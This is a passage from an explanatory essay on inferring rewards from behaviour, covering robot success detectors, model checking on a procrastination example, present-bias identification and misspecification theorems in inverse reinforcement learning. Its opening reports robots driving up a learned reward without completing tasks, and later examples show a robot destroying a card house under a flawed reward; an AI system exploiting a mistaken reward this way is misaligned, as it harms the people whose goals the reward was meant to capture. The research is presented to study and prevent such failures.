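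A reward model that overrates failures does more harm once a robot trains on it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward on a nut-assembly task rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) finds the same pattern with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, which often predicted high success when true success was low. Fixed classifiers had the same problem in 2018, with far less training data. RoboReward, used as a baseline in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), struggled to tell near-successes from successes. That paper's own detector, adapted with three videos of successful attempts per task, could replace the person who pressed a key to mark each success, although people still stepped in to guide the robot during training.

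Some researchers doubt that collecting failures is necessary. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures without any failure data, by checking whether the robot's internal signals differ from those in training and whether its planned actions are erratic. These checks can warn that a robot is in trouble, but they could miss a robot that spills nuts while moving smoothly in a familiar setting. Others argue that the real problem is information that cameras don't capture, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these attempts correctly without it. Their reply is convincing for spilled nuts, but less so for the robot that pressed too hard while scratching a patient.

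### What a picture of the finished room leaves out

A photograph of a finished task doesn't show how the task was done. Tian and colleagues asked a robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl on the way, but all three reward models still gave it high scores, and a photograph taken afterwards might look like a success.

Photographs also leave out anything that wasn't there when the user took them. If she photographed her tidy room before anyone built a card house on the table, every example shows the table bare, and a robot that flattens the card house and puts the cards in a drawer matches the examples exactly. She can add photographs that include a card house, but she has to think of it first, just as the designer of a reward has to think of adding a penalty for destroying one.

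Examples of success also don't show how bad each failure is. Designers sometimes supply that information by setting a threshold. *VLAW* (2026) found that a success detector answering yes or no accepted too many failures, so its designers counted an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. If the probabilities are accurate, that threshold is right when accepting a failure is four times as bad as rejecting a success.

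A threshold treats all failures alike, which is a problem for the cleaning robot. Suppose one plan tidies the room 90% of the time and flattens the card house the other 10%, while another tidies the room 80% of the time and leaves some clutter the other 20%. A robot that maximises the probability of success chooses the first plan. With the earlier losses of 50 for flattening the cards and 5 for leaving clutter, the first plan loses 5 points on average and the second loses 1. The owner has to supply those losses as well as the photographs for the robot to choose the second plan.

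## Testing a behaviour model on a worker who procrastinates

Photographs of a tidy room show a result that the owner approves of, but most records of human behaviour show only what people did, including what they put off, forgot or got wrong. A system that learns goals from these records therefore depends on its behaviour model. The example of a worker who leaves everything to the last day shows how much people can learn by testing such a model against data.

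### Nine days to finish a task

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a system that infers how much a woman called Alice cares about a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She has nine days. Each day she either works, which finishes the task but loses her 1 point, or waits, which loses her no points. Finishing earns her a later reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay, and the system has to infer R from her choices. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

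They compared two behaviour models. In the "Optimal" model, Alice picks the best action apart from random noise, and the system infers the amount of noise along with R. Without noise, she would work on day one if R outweighed the effort of the work, and never otherwise, because waiting only makes finishing slightly less valuable. After she had waited six days, this model put nearly all the posterior probability on values of R too low to outweigh the effort, which means that Alice doesn't care about the task. An assistant that relied on this estimate might have cancelled the task on day six.

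The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a cost or reward loses much of its weight with the first day of delay and then declines more slowly. A common formula divides its value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1, doing the work today costs Alice 1 point, but doing it tomorrow seems to cost only half a point. The next morning she faces the same comparison and puts the work off again. On day nine she can't put it off any longer, so she works if the discounted reward is still worth more than 1 point. Under this model, the posterior probability that she didn't care never became high.

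When Alice finally worked, the "Optimal" estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started. Under that model, the whole sequence made sense only as very noisy behaviour, and noisy choices are weak evidence of what someone wants. The estimate was no longer confidently wrong, but the calculation gave no sign that the model was bad, because Bayes' rule only compares a model's settings with each other and can't show that all of them are poor.

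Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare this to the problem of an employer who can't fully supervise an employee. The employee is a program that updates by Bayes' rule and assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The employer is a statistician who knows that none of them is. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, but these can still give badly wrong values for the quantity she cares about, so she has to check the model herself from outside it.

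### Comparing her record with simulated ones

As an illustration, suppose that Alice has had 20 tasks of this kind. She finished 16 of them on day nine and the other four on days five, six, seven and eight. The behaviour model is a simplified noisy one, in which she works with the same probability p on every day that a task is unfinished. Tran, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference*, give a recipe for posterior predictive checks, which for Alice comes to this:

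1. Fit the model. Alice worked on 20 of 170 days, so with a uniform prior the posterior for p centres on about 12%.
2. Simulate new data. Draw a value of p from the posterior, generate 20 tasks with it, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Choose a discrepancy, which is a number that summarises some feature of a data set. Here it is the number of tasks finished on day nine.
4. Compare. Count how often the simulated number is at least as high as the real one.

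To finish on day nine, Alice has to wait eight times and then work. The probability of this is (1 − p)⁸ × p, which peaks at 4.3% when p = 1/9. Whatever p is, the simulated records therefore average fewer than one last-day finish in 20 tasks, and the chance of 16 or more is below one in a billion billion, so the check rejects the model.

The standard Boltzmann model does no better than a constant daily chance of working. If the task is worth less to Alice than the effort of doing it, working leaves her worse off by almost the same amount on any day, so the formula gives almost the same chance of working every day. If the task is worth more than the effort, working today is slightly better than working tomorrow. The formula then gives at least a 50% chance of working each day, so the chance that she reaches day nine without having worked is at most 1 in 256. In either case, the chance that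 she finishes on the last day is at most 4.3%.

Whether the check finds a fault depends on the discrepancy the statistician chooses. If she had compared the share of days on which Alice worked, she would have found none, because fitting p made that share about 12% in the simulated records, matching the 12% in the real one. She would have found a fault by counting missed tasks, because the model predicts that Alice misses about six in 20 and Alice missed none. Gelman and Shalizi describe a similar case from research on social networks. Some fitted models matched the real networks on average, but only because they generated a mixture of two kinds of network, neither of which looked anything like the real ones.

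### Whether a check can test the prior

Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one more assumption in the model. It affects the posterior, which affects the simulated data, so a bad prior can show up in a check. They have met Bayesian colleagues who saw no point in checking their models because they considered the prior a personal belief, which nobody else can call wrong. Gelman and Shalizi reply that most statisticians don't believe their own models, so the priors in those models can hardly be reports of what they believe.

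Suppose the designer had been sure that Alice works on half of all days, and had given p a prior as strong as 1,000 days of evidence. After her 170 real days, the posterior would still centre on 44%, so the simulated Alice would work on about 44% of days, compared with 12% for the real Alice. The same comparison showed no mismatch with a uniform prior, and nothing else has changed, so this mismatch is caused by the new prior.

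Gelman and Shalizi concede that a prior yields predictions only in combination with a likelihood, but they add that, for a Bayesian, a likelihood also needs a prior to yield predictions. They take for granted that models are false and check them to learn how they fail. They recommend discrepancy measures that are sensitive to the errors that would spoil the intended inference.

Their own research on American voters shows how this can work. They began with a model in which each state had its own level of Republican support but income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves didn't match the survey data, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They learned that the votes of rich and poor people differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model failed when they tried to estimate the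 votes of different ethnic groups, so they expanded it again.

The psychologist John Kruschke agrees that statisticians should compare real data with simulated data, but he distrusts the probability calculated from the comparison. In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) generated 50 points from a curve with some outliers, fitted a straight line to them, and measured curvature with a discrepancy based on four of the points. The simulated value exceeded the real one 11.6% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the check failed to reject the line. He then fitted the model that had actually generated the data and searched for a discrepancy that would count against it. He found one with a probability of 3.2%, which would reject the true model.

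His remedy is to add the suspected pattern to the model and estimate its size by Bayes' rule. When he added a term for curvature, he estimated it at 0.23 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.26), so the data clearly didn't follow a straight line. A statistician who has to estimate a specific term also can't keep trying arbitrary discrepancies until one gives the answer she wants.

Kruschke's warning matters for borderline results, and Alice's is not borderline. The mismatch would still be overwhelming if the statistician had tried a million discrepancies before counting last-day finishes. Kruschke's remedy is harder to apply to Alice. Curvature is a feature of the data, so a term for it only has to describe the points better, whereas a term that explains why Alice finishes late has to represent a cause, and several causes could explain the late finishes.

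### Three repairs that predict the same data

The table continues the illustration with three ways to repair the model of Alice. All three subtract 1 point for doing the work and leave out the tiny penalty for delay.

| Repair | Why Alice waits | What the finished task is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Everything after today counts half as much | 3 |
| Enjoyment of pressure | Working on the last day gives her a thrill worth 0.5 | 1 |
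| False belief about the deadline | She wrongly thinks the client wants the work on day nine itself, and that anything earlier has a 50% chance of coming back to be redone | 1.5 |

In the discounting model, working today gives Alice 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, while planning to work tomorrow gives her (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so waiting is better by half a point on each of the first eight days. On day nine she gets 0.5 from working and nothing from waiting. The other two models produce the same differences. With β = 7.2, the Boltzmann formula puts the chance of working at 2.7% on each of the first eight days and 97.3% on the last. All three models predict 15.7 last-day finishes in 20 tasks, which fits the 16 she had.

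The possible explanations for Alice's procrastination imply different goals. If she discounts the future, an assistant that did the task for her on day one would help her. If she enjoys pressure, it would take away what she likes best about the task. If she has the deadline wrong, the assistant could tell her the correct one.

Another thousand tasks of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the three models, so the statistician's posterior probabilities would stay equal to her prior ones. She might give discounting more weight because it is common, but that preference wouldn't change the simulated data, so no check could count against it. The claim that priors are testable therefore holds for a prior on how often Alice works, but not for a prior on why she waits. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that a model can pass every check and still contain quantities that the data don't determine, and they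 find it "somewhat dubious" to claim that a prior settles such quantities.

Kruschke's remedy doesn't distinguish discounting from the thrill of the last day either. If the statistician adds a term for only one of them, its estimate will be clearly above zero, whichever she chooses.

A week before a task arrives, someone could ask Alice to book a day for it, which would help distinguish the possible explanations for her delay. If she discounts, she should choose day one, because all nine days are still in the future and finishing early is slightly better. She should choose day nine if she enjoys pressure or has the deadline wrong, but in the second case she should switch to day one once someone corrects her. These predictions assume that she answers honestly and will stick to her booking.

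### Waiting for an easier day

Economists have studied the same problem for tax returns, patent applications and parking fines. Some have classified people as procrastinators because they finish close to the deadline. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows that this is weak evidence. It measures procrastination by present bias, an extra discount that a person applies to everything after today, as Alice does in the discounting repair. A factor of 1 means no present bias, and Alice's would be 0.5.

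They point out that someone without present bias may also wait, because the work may be easier tomorrow. They assume that the difficulty of doing the task varies at random from day to day, with the same distribution throughout. Then the chance that a person finishes on a given day, if she hasn't already, never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not she is present-biased. They also prove the converse, that for any pattern of chances that never falls and any degree of present bias, including none, some distribution of difficulty would make a person produce exactly that pattern, provided that she either predicts her future bias correctly or doesn't expect it at all.

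Alice's daily probability of working is 2.7% for eight days and then 97.3%. Because it never falls, the theorem gives a fourth repair. Suppose she has no present bias and the finished task is worth 1.5 units of effort to her. The work takes 1 unit on most days, none on 2.7% of days, and more than 1.5 on another 2.7%. On an ordinary day before the deadline, waiting is worth slightly more to her than working, so she works early only on a day when the task takes no effort. On day nine she works unless the task would take more than 1.5 units. This gives the same probabilities as the other three repairs.

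An analyst can get a single estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, but the estimate then depends on that shape. In an example from Heidhues and Strack, a person without present bias faces costs drawn from a uniform distribution. An analyst who knows the correct mean and variance but assumes a different shape, such as normal or log-normal, estimates a present-bias factor between 0.56 and 0.82, which would count as strong present bias. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that an analyst with a realistic amount of noisy data would struggle to notice the mistake.

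Richer data can help. The analyst could also learn each day how much the person would pay to keep her option of finishing later. In the paper's example, 20 days of these answers are enough to estimate her present bias closely, but five days provide almost no information about it.

More complicated deadlines don't seem to help much. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, consider tasks with several deadlines and a further penalty for missing each one, as with New York parking tickets. In their main example, the deadlines fall on days 20, 40 and 60. When they change the present-bias factor from 1 to 0.8 and adjust two numbers in the cost distribution to compensate, the daily chances of finishing hardly change. An analyst with enough data could tell the two cases apart, but Heffetz and his coauthors doubt that anyone could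 do so in practice.

They also consider people who forget. A model that includes forgetting can produce patterns of behaviour that a model without it can't, so forgetting should be easier to detect, though they suspect that real data rarely vary enough to show it. Forgetting would be a fifth explanation for Alice's behaviour if a reminder arrived on the morning of day nine.

### Right on 99 days out of 100

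Counting last-day finishes showed that the constant-chance model of Alice was wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a wrong theory would pass the more usual test of how many actions it predicts. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that models her goal correctly could be right every time, but if it gets two days wrong, its accuracy is 98%, which is lower than the wrong theory's.

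Scoring the probabilities instead of counting correct guesses doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the wrong theory gives a probability of 99% to what she does on each of the 99 boring days, and 1% to what she does on day 100, which is what she was working towards. Its log-likelihood is 99 × log 0.99 + log 0.01, or −5.6. A theory that gets her goal right but describes her habits only roughly might give each of her 100 actions a probability of 94%, for a log-likelihood of −6.2, so the wrong theory would still score higher.

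A discrepancy measured only on day 100 reverses the result, since the right theory gives the worker's action a probability of 94% and the wrong one 1%. Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. Tran and colleagues also distinguish "targeted" discrepancies, which summarise one component of the data, from "omnibus" ones, which summarise overall fit. But the designer has to know which predictions to target, and if she hasn't considered that the boring work might lead to something, she has no reason to treat day 100 differently from the other days.

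One reply is that the details of real behaviour should favour the correct theory. Someone revising for an exam spends longer on the topics she finds hard, and a theory that includes the exam should predict this better than a theory that she likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reply reasonable but not reliable. They point to earlier language models. Linguists held that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that predicted each word from the few words before it scored better than models built on trees. A theory can be right about the underlying mechanism and still predict worse because its details are wrong.

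### Checks on real inferred rewards

Researchers run some checks on the behaviour models behind inferred rewards. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example about doctors. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. A researcher using inverse reinforcement learning may then conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors get a quarter of their decisions wrong. It is equally plausible that the doctors are right and the records are incomplete.

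The method measures how much information would have to be missing from the records for the decisions to look nearly optimal. It first infers a single reward from the records as they are. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for small adjustments to it for each patient that account for the remaining decisions. The total size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

The tests used simulated cancer treatment, where features could be hidden deliberately, and real intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure. Accuracy here is the share of treatment decisions that the model matches.

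| Data | Accuracy without adjustments | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator, one feature hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator, only time visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grow as the researchers hide more useful information, as they should if they measure missing information. The higher accuracy is weaker evidence, because the method fits its extra numbers to the same decisions used to measure accuracy. In intensive care, it can use up to 120 extra numbers for each patient's stay (30 locations times four possible treatments), and almost any model would match the decisions better with that many.

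The unadjusted model's failures are more informative. In a simulated navigation task, an agent had to turn left or right at one place, depending on a fact missing from the records. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted nearly every action elsewhere but only 67.9% of those near the turn. A single accuracy figure for the whole route would have mostly hidden this gap, much as the 99% figure hides the error on day 100.

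Finding the misfit doesn't explain it. Benac and colleagues write that someone who trusts the records should conclude that the doctors make mistakes, while someone who trusts the doctors should conclude that the records are incomplete. Their method assumes that the doctors can be trusted, and a large adjustment can't show whether that assumption was justified.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, repaired a behaviour model in a different way. The standard model assumes that people plan to the end of a task. The researchers assumed limited foresight instead, which can be longer in some situations than in others. They fitted both versions to data from people playing two games, one about crossing a road and one about overtaking on a highway, and tested them on rounds they had not used for fitting.

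| Game | Players | Accuracy with full planning | Accuracy with limited foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 52 | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on a highway | 47 | 62.9% | 71.8% |

The researchers also had each fitted model play the games and compared its play with the participants', which is close to a posterior predictive check. The model with limited foresight again came closer. This is good evidence that the standard model of planning is wrong for these players. It is less clear that replacing it changed what anyone would conclude about their goals, because the inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method. Kim and colleagues note that many combinations of a reward and a way of planning can produce the same behaviour. They do have some outside evidence for the inferred depth of planning, which correlated with the players' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness,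 even though the model had not seen those reports.

Other researchers check an inferred reward against a reward they already know. *IR³* (2026) trains language models on five known reward models, infers a reward from each language model's behaviour, and compares it with the known one. This tests the inferred reward directly, but it isn't possible with people because, as *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) explains, nobody has access to a person's true reward. Researchers therefore begin with simulated people whose rewards they wrote themselves. Tests on simulated people, like the earlier test on the Pong program, can't show that a behaviour model fits real people.

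No one seems to have published a count of how many inferred rewards go through a posterior predictive check. In statistics the check is routine, and *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) presents model checking as the final step of an analysis. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers more often report accuracy on held-out actions, or how well an agent trained on the inferred reward performs. They appear to rarely simulate behaviour and compare it with the real behaviour on a feature chosen for its bearing on the person's goals. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) does advise researchers to verify that a model accurately describes the demonstrated behaviour before they interpret it. But according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), most methods assume a behaviour model instead of learning one from data.

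*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that has inferred preferences from choices for decades. Researchers in the two fields also have different goals. The economists want to test theories and predict how people would respond to new policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, where the tax has always been high. They need to infer the preferences correctly, because behaviour under one tax rate can't show what people would do under another. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly want an agent that performs well.

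For some products, a model may only need to perform well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A driver can ignore a suggested route if the model has mistaken a habit for a preference, but Alice would have no such option if an assistant cancelled her task on day six.

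## How small errors in a behaviour model distort the inferred reward

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that psychology and machine learning can make behaviour models more accurate, but that no model will ever be free of error. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) write that "the entire framework of reward learning seems ill-fated" if small errors in the model can cause catastrophic errors in the reward.

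### When two behaviour models are interchangeable

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The function g is the real process that turns a person's reward into behaviour, and f is the process that the system assumes. The system observes g(R*), the behaviour that her true reward R* produces. It then settles on a reward R′ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model, so that

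f(R′) = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so the error cannot come from an unlucky sample. The wrong model also fits her behaviour perfectly, so testing its predictions on more behaviour of the same kind would not reveal the error.

They call f robust to g if every reward the system could infer is equivalent to the true one. They also require that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, and that it can explain any behaviour g produces. Two rewards are weakly equivalent if they have the same best policies, and strictly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Strict equivalence matters when the best policy is unavailable and the robot has to choose among the others.

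Only three kinds of change to a reward keep the whole ranking. A designer can multiply every number by the same positive constant, add the safe kind of shaping used for driving rewards (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), or move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average reward the same. So f is robust to g exactly when the person behaves as f would predict for some equivalent reward.

The table shows which errors the three standard models tolerate. Maximum causal entropy assumes that a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions.

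| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the model fails even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

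The optimal model does badly because it treats every action a person takes as one of the best available to her. A wrong β usually does less damage in the Boltzmann model because the system can compensate by rescaling the reward. If it assumes she is twice as rational as she is, it infers that everything matters half as much to her, and the ranking stays the same. In the card house example, doubling β did change the robot's conclusion, because the designer had fixed the size of the candidate rewards, so the robot could not rescale them. A wrong scale also causes problems when someone adds the inferred reward to another one, such as a hand-written penalty for breakages.

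The Boltzmann model's tolerance in the middle column is wide, but Alice's behaviour falls outside it. If she procrastinates because of present bias, her best action on day one is to work, yet she nearly always waits.

### A discount that is wrong by a thousandth

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount on future reward, or to a wrong model of how the world responds to actions (its dynamics). In their first paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount would still lead to a similar ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) test such claims using a distance between rewards. They first remove everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, including the overall scale, and then compare what is left. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way,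 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

Under this distance measure, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, however close the assumed discount is to the real one.

For example, suppose the owner loses 8 points from the effort of tidying in the evening and gains 10 points the next day. She multiplies the next day's points by 0.9, so tidying is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 point. Her choices reveal this 1 point, but the system assumes a discount factor of 0.899. These are two of the rewards it could infer.

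| Inferred reward for tidying | Inferred reward for a tidy room the next day | Total with a discount of 0.899 | Total with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.99 | 10 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 8,991 | −10,000 | 1 | −9 |

Both rows fit her behaviour perfectly. The top row's reward is almost exactly right. The bottom row's reward implies that she loves the effort of tidying and hates the result. A robot that planned with that reward and the correct discount would conclude that she is better off not tidying.

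If the robot instead plans with the same wrong discount in the same house, the errors cancel, because the inferred reward and the wrong discount together reproduce her choices. The harm comes when someone later corrects the discount without inferring the reward again, or uses the reward in a new setting. But people who only want to reproduce her choices in the same house could imitate her without inferring a reward.

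Errors in the assumed dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose the owner's card house has a 10% chance of collapsing when she carries it to a shelf. She values an intact arrival at 10 points and a collapse at −50, so carrying it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points more to her than leaving it. The system wrongly assumes that the chance of collapse is 20%.

| Inferred value of an intact arrival | Inferred value of a collapse | Average if 20% collapse | Average if 10% collapse |
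|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −60 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −5 | 40 | 4 | −0.5 |

Her choices fit all three rows, including the one in which she enjoys seeing her house of cards collapse. If the system had assumed the correct 10%, her choices still wouldn't have determined the two values, but every pair that fit them would have given carrying an average of 4. Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed probability is wrong, the average under the real probability can be any number.

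They also prove that in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two rewards with nearly opposite rankings can produce almost the same behaviour. If the owner prefers keeping her cards by 0.01 points, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that she keeps them 50.25% of the time, and if she prefers clearing them away by 0.01 points, 49.75%. An observer who is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore get her preference backwards. The mistake isn't very worrying here, because she hardly cares either way, but the distance between rewards ignores scale, so this reversal counts as much as one over 50 points. Excluding very small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a reward can contain large numbers that don't affect the ranking and still leave her nearly indifferent.

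### A tiny bias in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues measure errors differently. Their reward depends on a parameter θ, which can be one number or several, and the reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. The behaviour error is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

Their negative result covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. They construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every possible reward, but the squared error in the reward the system infers for that person is more than half the largest possible.

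In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The system assumes that she follows the Boltzmann formula, and she does, with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, numbers in a tiny interval around one particular value are a billion times more attractive to her than the formula allows. If that value is 1 and the system sees her pick it, the system infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0.

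The interval can be so narrow that she picks from it less than once in a thousand times, so her behaviour stays close to the model. Yet each number inside it is more probable than any number outside, so the researchers can say that the record contains her most likely action. They concede that the example is contrived, because the bias is placed exactly at the recorded action and a typical record of her choices wouldn't look like this one.

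### A condition that keeps the error small

The same paper proves that the reward error stays bounded if the person's behaviour and the model are both strongly log-concave in θ. This means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards, at a rate of at least some positive number c. An action can become more popular as θ rises and then less popular, but it can't recover after that. Under this condition,

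average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually gets into.

Suppose θ is the number of points by which someone prefers tea to coffee, between −0.5 and 0.5. She is indifferent, so she picks each half the time. The model overestimates everyone's taste for tea and predicts that an indifferent person picks it 57% of the time, so the divergence is 0.01. To explain why she picks tea less often than predicted, the system infers that she prefers coffee by 0.28 points. For this model c is at least 0.2, so the bound allows an error of about 0.31. The error in the inferred reward is therefore modest, like the error in the model, and the bound is close to it.

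The condition doesn't always hold. Hong and colleagues found a case on a nine-square grid in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that nobody has established how often it holds. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Finally, they object to the measure of reward error, because two numerically close rewards can produce opposite rankings.

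These objections show why the two papers reach such different conclusions. In the evening tidying example, the system can trade reward today against reward tomorrow without changing any prediction. The logarithm of each probability is flat along that line, so c is zero and the bound is uninformative. The condition therefore excludes the ambiguity that lets a tiny error in the discount distort the inferred reward so much. A designer can make the condition more plausible by describing the reward with only a few numbers, but then she must be sure those numbers can represent what the person wants.

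### Tests with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues also derive how far a wrong discount can push behaviour away from the model. The divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference between the discounts) / ((1 − one discount) × (1 − the other)).

With the five actions, largest reward of 3 and discount of 0.98 used in the paper's experiments, the limit is 500 for a person whose real discount is 0.97. A divergence of 0.01 already corresponds to a visible error, so this limit is far too high to be reassuring, and the argument has to depend on the experiments.

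| Task | What the system has to infer | How the person differs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three grids of 8 by 4 squares | The value of the goal, which is 3 (the system considers 64 values from 1 to 4) | She underestimates the 30% chance of slipping, or discounts the future too heavily |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | The position of the landing pad (32 values from 0 to 1) | She misjudges the power of the engines, or is still learning |
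| The same, with simpler controls | The position of the landing pad | Real mistakes by 10 people |

In the grids, the person could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 instead of crossing dangerous ground to the goal. Someone who discounts future rewards too heavily prefers the waypoint, and a system with the wrong model may take this preference as evidence that the goal isn't worth much. In all the simulated tests, small divergences between the model and the person's actual behaviour led to small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

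The 10 real players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed more and more of the imitation into a model of a near-perfect pilot. As they did, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the result.

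This is encouraging, but the tests improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which researchers can't do in practice. A psychologist who corrects one bias may leave another that used to offset it. The system also had to infer only one number in every test, so large rewards that cancel each other out could hardly arise.

### Worst cases and typical ones

Skalse and Abate's theorems describe worst cases. As Skalse and Abate note, a single pair of rewards is enough to make a model count as not robust, even if it works for most others. The examples above also need strange rewards, such as 8,991 points for the effort of tidying. A prior that favours small or simple rewards makes these unlikely, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward is still among them. The inferred reward then depends substantially on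 the prior on rewards, which we cannot check against any record of behaviour, just as we cannot check the prior on why Alice waits.

Hong and colleagues' bound and experiments come closer to describing typical cases, but only when the model's error is small. Neither paper gives reason to think that a large error, such as ignoring Alice's present bias, would distort the inferred reward only slightly.

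### Accurate on average, and costly anyway

A reward that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a system learns a reward from records of 1,000 cleanings and is exactly right about 999 of them. In the other one, the cleaner flattened a card house. The learned reward gives that cleaning 10 points, but the owner would give it −50. The average error is only 0.06 points. But if tidying around the cards earns 5 points, a robot trained on this reward will flatten every card house it finds, because flattening earns 10, and its regret will be 55 points in each of those rooms.

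A small average error limits regret only if it is small compared with how often each kind of behaviour appears in the records. Here an average below 0.055 would have prevented the failure, because the error on the rare cleaning would have been too small to reverse the ranking. If cleaners flattened a card house only once in a million cleanings, the average would have to be below 0.000055. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, which may hardly appear in the records.

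In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study a related failure, in which a learned reward stops working when someone reuses it to train a new agent from scratch. They point out that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the final performance of the agent trained alongside it, which may be weak evidence that the reward captures the intended behaviour. One likely reason for the failure is that the first agent's attempts lead to corrections in the reward where that agent needs them, while a new agent visits different states.

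Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't solve this problem either. It limits the error in the reward's parameters, but they acknowledge that even a small error there can lead to a large loss in a new environment.

### The same error in a hand-written reward

A wrong reward has the same effect on a robot whether a system inferred it or a person wrote it. In both cases, the worst possible regret is at most a constant times the distance between the wrong reward and the true one, as Skalse and Abate measure it, times the gap between the best and worst policies.

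A small mistake in a hand-written reward can cause only a small loss, whatever the task. If every number in the reward is wrong by at most 0.01, then over 200 steps the total for any policy is wrong by at most 2 points, so the policy that looks best can be at most 4 points worse than the real best. A behaviour model has no such guarantee, and an error of 0.001 in the discount was enough to reverse a preference.

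In practice, though, hand-written rewards often contain large mistakes, as with the robot that flattened the card house and the many invalid rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues. So the theorems support specifying rewards when the designer is nearly right, but they are little help in judging whether she is nearly right more often with a reward or with a behaviour model. She is also more likely to find a mistake in a reward, since a behaviour model can predict perfectly even with the wrong discount.

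### Choosing where to watch

Researchers have recently tried to remove the ambiguity by observing people in more than one environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the system choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates a task. In a robotics laboratory, for example, changing an object's weight or friction is easy, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time.

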